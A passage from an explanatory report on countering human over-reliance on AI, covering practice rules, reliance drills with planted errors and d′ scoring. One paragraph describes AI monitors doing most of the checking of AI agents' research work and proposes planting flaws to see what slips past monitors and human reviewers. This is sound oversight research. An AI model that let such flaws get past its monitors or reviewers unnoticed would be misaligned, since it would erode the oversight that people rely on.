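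Designers can also limit how much help an AI gives. Limits make most sense when people are trying to learn, as with the chess students who improved less when they could ask for the best move. When people just need the right answer, withholding part of the solution may remove what they need to check it. *AI Watchdog* describes research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

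An interface can draw people's attention to how they use AI help instead of limiting that help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which people practised fractions with a language model and later took a test without it. Some received metacognitive feedback (feedback on their own thinking), which reduced how much of the work they handed to the model. This reduction is useful only if people then do better alone.

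Other designers want AI to challenge what its users think. *Tools for Thought* (Tankelevitch, Glassman et al., 2025) describes work on systems that act as "provocateurs" or coaches. An objection can point out something the person hadn't considered. But if the AI objects to every answer, right or wrong, its objections don't help the person tell which answers to reject. An objection is more useful if it names something the person can check. For example, an AI could add to a diagnosis that it would be wrong if the patient had recently been in a country with malaria, and the doctor could ask the patient.

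Ghosh and colleagues tested similar questions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Some people first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most. The abstract therefore recommends the questions about assumptions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group in over-reliance. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group even seemed to judge the drafts less accurately than the control group. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, even though people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts.

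### Practice without the AI

People need unaided skill for when the AI is down, because nothing on the screen can help them then. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe how US regulators try to preserve such skill in other fields. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes a test each year.

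Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. But encouraging practice isn't enough. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

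Practice takes time, and better AI makes it harder to justify. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for when people and an automated checker look for errors together. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation catches 87% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the strongest, it catches 99% while the checker works, but it stops practising and catches only 21.5% when the checker fails. The percentages depend on the values they assumed, but the incentive is realistic, because a manager who sees almost no errors for two years will find it hard to keep paying for practice.

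Training that starts after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. Suppose a clinic's staff lose 10% of their skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. To have enough skill until then, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum. They need a smaller reserve if working without the AI keeps their skills up. The clinic can also protect patients by referring more of them to specialists. In the simulation, accepting a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises the share of errors that the least practised organisation catches from 21.5% to about 51%, with no extra skill.

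### Planting errors

An employer can test whether people check an AI's output by planting mistakes in it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, call this a reliance drill and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In one of their examples, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients. During a drill, the AI inserts a mistake that could harm the patient, and an investigator watches whether the doctor corrects it. If the doctor doesn't, someone has to stop the email before it reaches the patient.

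The planted mistake should be one the doctor would have avoided working alone. Otherwise, failing the drill may only show that the case was hard. Where such a mistake could cause a disaster, as in the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

Drills also need to include work without planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Gan and Gan recommend a measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations. Suppose Carol flags 90% of the planted errors (hits) but also 40% of the sound emails (false alarms), while David flags 75% and 5%. Carol's d′ is about 1.5 and David's is about 2.3. David misses more errors but is much better at telling sound emails from flawed ones. The test has to be fairly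 large, since even 100 flawed and 100 sound cases leave a noticeable margin of error.

Drills can also make staff underestimate an AI's reliability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and people used it less when they saw more errors. If an AI makes mistakes in three emails out of 100 and managers plant three more, doctors may conclude that it makes mistakes twice as often as it does. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill afterwards, when managers can say which mistakes were planted. They also warn that staff may feel anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI systems that their employer can't monitor.

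AI companies have reason to test their own reviewers this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors do most of the checking of AI agents' research work, and less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. The paper proposes planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. As of November 2026, nobody had published such a test of the human reviewers.

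### Why people get around these measures

Most of these measures take up the user's time, while the benefit often goes to someone else or appears only in the rare cases when the AI is wrong. A doctor who waits 30 seconds for each of 40 answers loses 20 minutes a day. If the AI is right 97% of the time, about 39 of those waits prevent no error. Understandably, people click through these measures or open another chatbot.

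People also tend to judge a measure by how it feels. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all three measures made people rate the advice as less helpful, including the warning that improved their use of it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that keeps whichever version users rate highest may therefore remove the measures that work.

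Few of these measures have been tested with current models in ordinary work. The experiments on forcing, explanations, sources and warnings mostly recruited paid participants online for an hour or less, and used a simulated AI or GPT-4o. Those participants couldn't easily switch to another tool and didn't have time to get used to a warning. The school trial of an AI tutor that guided students instead of giving answers took place in real classes, but with GPT-4. Practice rules have a longer record in cockpits and reactors than with language models. Formal proof is the exception, since developers already use it to check the work of their newest models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is also limited so far, but argue against waiting for more, because slow harms such as skill loss are hard to detect early.

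An employer could run a better test at modest cost. It could introduce a safeguard in half of its clinics, run the same drills in all of them for six months, and count the planted errors that doctors miss and the sound answers they reject. It would also need to survey doctors anonymously about how often they had used a different AI to avoid the safeguard.
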